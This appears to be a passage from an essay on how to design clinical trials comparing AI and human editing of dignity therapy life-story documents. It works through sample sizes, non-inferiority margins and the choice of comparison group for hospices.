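Editing is the best place to start. A person conducts every interview, so the recording is sound even if the editing goes wrong. The researchers assign each transcript at random to a human editor or a model, and the same facilitator checks the result and reads it to the patient. To count errors, they can have every transcript edited both ways, as the Johns Hopkins researchers did, while each patient hears only the assigned version. Because both edits come from the same interview, differences between life stories don't affect the comparison.

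Everyone in this trial gets the therapy and only the editor differs, so researchers can randomise individual patients. Wilkie and colleagues instead switched whole clinics at once in their American trial, and the groups were not well matched. The treated patients were more distressed at the start, and 85% of them were White, compared with 71% in usual care.

Ideally, patients would answer the questionnaires before learning who had edited their story. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Preferences in Empathetic Communication by AI vs Human Authorship* tested the researchers' expectation that patients would prefer human messages more strongly once they knew who wrote them. Arthur could agree beforehand to either kind of editor and learn which it was before deciding whether Susan may have the pages. Susan will have to know, because he asked for a note about the program, so her answers will partly reflect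 what she thinks of AI.

A trial of model interviewers is harder. Patients have to know whether they are talking to a person, and researchers would need separate groups of patients because people revise a story each time they tell it. They should record what patients chose to disclose, how many details the interviewer introduced first, and how often someone had to step in. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* compared ratings of its model with ratings of the patients' own doctors, so the two scores reflect different conversations as well as different listeners. This trial should wait for good results on editing, because the recording can be used to correct an editor's mistakes but not an interviewer's.

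Comparing an interview that leads to a document with the same interview alone would show what the document adds. The 2017 trial tried this, but only 56 people completed it. Cheaper editing might make a larger trial affordable, and patients in the group without a document could keep the recording. If they did just as well as the other group, the software would be justified only if the document helped families, which should be judged from the recipients' answers.

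### How many patients

The size of a trial depends on how much patients' scores vary. On the Dignity Impact Scale the standard deviation, a measure of that spread, was 4.3 points before treatment in the American trial. The usual formula for the number of patients in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference the trial is designed to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For a gain of 2 points, which is one step up on two of the seven statements, n is 2 × 7.84 × 18.49 ÷ 4, or about 73 patients per group. In the 2011 trial, 26% of patients did not complete the study. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit 99 per group to end with 73.

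A hospice that wants to save staff time only needs to know that the model isn't much worse than a human editor. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers decide beforehand how much worse they would tolerate, and the model passes if the results rule out anything beyond that margin. With a margin of 1 point, the formula gives about 290 patients per group, with 80% power and a 2.5% chance of passing a model that is really a full point worse. To allow for losing 26% of patients, the researchers would have to recruit about 392 per group, or 784 altogether. The largest dignity therapy trial so far analysed data from 579 patients.

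Those figures assume that the model and the human editor are in fact equally good. If the model is really half a point worse, which the margin allows, about 1,160 patients per group would have to finish for the trial to have the same chance of passing it. Other assumptions matter as well:

| Assumption changed | Patients per group who must finish |
|---|---|
| None (standard deviation 4.3, margin 1 point) | 290 |
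| Standard deviation of 4.7, as in usual care at the end of the American trial | 347 |
| Researchers adjust for starting scores, which correlate 0.5 with final scores | 218 |
| Margin of half a point | 1,160 |
| Each facilitator sees 20 patients, all in the same group | 566 |

The last row adjusts for clustering, which the basic formula ignores. Patients who share a facilitator tend to have similar scores, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated people. The row assumes that differences between facilitators account for 5% of the variation in scores, which multiplies the number of patients needed by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Differences between hospitals can have a similar effect, and Kittelson's protocol allowed for them to account for up to 40% of the variation. Clustering increases the number needed much less if every facilitator works with patients in both groups.

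The 1-point margin is generous, because the estimated benefit of dignity therapy over usual care in the American trial was 1.85 points, and a model could lose more than half of that and still pass. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.1 points. If it is near the low end, a model judged "no worse" might do no more for patients than usual care. Wilkie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows the smallest difference on the scale that matters to patients. Researchers should ask some patients and families what difference would matter to them before choosing a margin, rather than settle on 1 point because it makes the trial affordable.

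Careless work also helps a model pass a non-inferiority trial. Rushed interviews and polite answers make the two groups look alike, which is the result the supplier wants. In an ordinary trial, the same faults make a real benefit harder to see.

A trial this large would also be slow. Wilkie and colleagues took just over four years to enrol their patients at six centres, and at that pace enrolling 784 patients would take more than five. The model would be long out of date by then. A big trial makes more sense as a test of the whole procedure, in which a person interviews, a model suggests cuts, a person checks and the patient hears the draft. The hospice can then repeat the cheaper checks on documents whenever the model changes.

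Those checks need far fewer patients. Suppose human-edited stories of 2,000 words contain two unsupported statements on average, and model-edited ones contain four. If these errors occur independently, about 12 stories from each editor would be enough to detect the difference, with the same power and false-positive rate as before. If the errors come in clumps of four, detecting it would take about 48 stories from each editor.

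Faster editing is perhaps the most promising benefit, and a trial of reasonable size could test it. In a 2011 trial, 65% of the patients assigned to dignity therapy completed it. If faster editing raised that to 80%, a trial with 138 patients per group would probably detect the difference. The trial would not need extra patients to allow for deaths, because a death before the read-back would be counted as an outcome.

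Faster editing could also make a good programme look worse than it is. If it lets sicker patients finish, their worse scores will lower the model group's average, while equally sick patients in the other group will have died before anyone could survey them. Researchers should therefore report completion rates and scores together.

### Whether the fair comparison is with nothing

Someone selling life-story software could object to most of these designs because, for most dying people, the alternative to a model is no document at all rather than a trained editor with three hours to spare. Velasco Yanez and colleagues cite estimates that 56.8 million people need palliative care each year and that only 14% of them receive it. Dignity therapy reaches far fewer. *Dignity therapy online* (Bentley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) says it is not widely used because it takes too much time and money.

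Much of this is true. Four pages with a wrong date and an unnecessary sentence may be worth a great deal to a daughter who would otherwise have nothing. If hospices had to wait for proof that a model edits as well as an experienced chaplain, thousands of people would die with their stories untold while researchers were still recruiting participants.

Comparing patients in the programme with people who received nothing would not show how much the model contributed. If a kind facilitator spends an hour with each patient and a model then tidies the transcript, the patients may well do better than people who got neither. The supplier would credit the software, although the trial would show only that the programme as a whole works.

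The alternative to a model's help is seldom no help at all. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Legacy Intervention Family Enactment (LIFE)* describes a project in which retired volunteers did legacy work with palliative care patients and their caregivers. *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Self-Written, Tele-Delivered, LGBTQ+-Affirming Adaptation* (2026) concerns a version of dignity therapy that patients write themselves. Even usual care may include some help. In PlainTrial's *Dyadic Life Review Intervention for Older Patients With Advanced Cancer*, a planned trial with 60 participants, the comparison group gets a referral to social work. An even cheaper option is for a relative to ask questions from a printed list and record the answers on a phone. The recording will ramble, but nobody will have added motives that the person didn't express.

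A life-story document can misquote people, and a bad one might lead Susan to doubt her own memories of her father. A good average score for comfort shouldn't cancel out that harm, so a trial that compares having a document with having none still has to count separately the recipients who were hurt or misled.

A hospice may also read that the software did better than no help and let its volunteers or trained editor go, even though the trial would not have compared the software with them.

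The comparison should therefore match the choice a hospice has. A hospice that already offers dignity therapy should compare the model with its own editors, while one without the staff for it should compare the model with a phone for recording and a printed list of questions, which it could provide immediately. Giving the comparison group a phone and questions is also kinder than putting them on a waiting list, since a patient with three weeks left would probably die before a four-week wait ended. If families value the plain recording as much as the edited pages and find fewer distortions in it, the hospice should give people the phone.

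Some patients would still need an editor. Arthur, for example, doesn't want Susan to hear everything he said, so an unedited recording wouldn't suit him. Researchers running a trial should ask patients at the start whether they would be content to leave an unedited recording.
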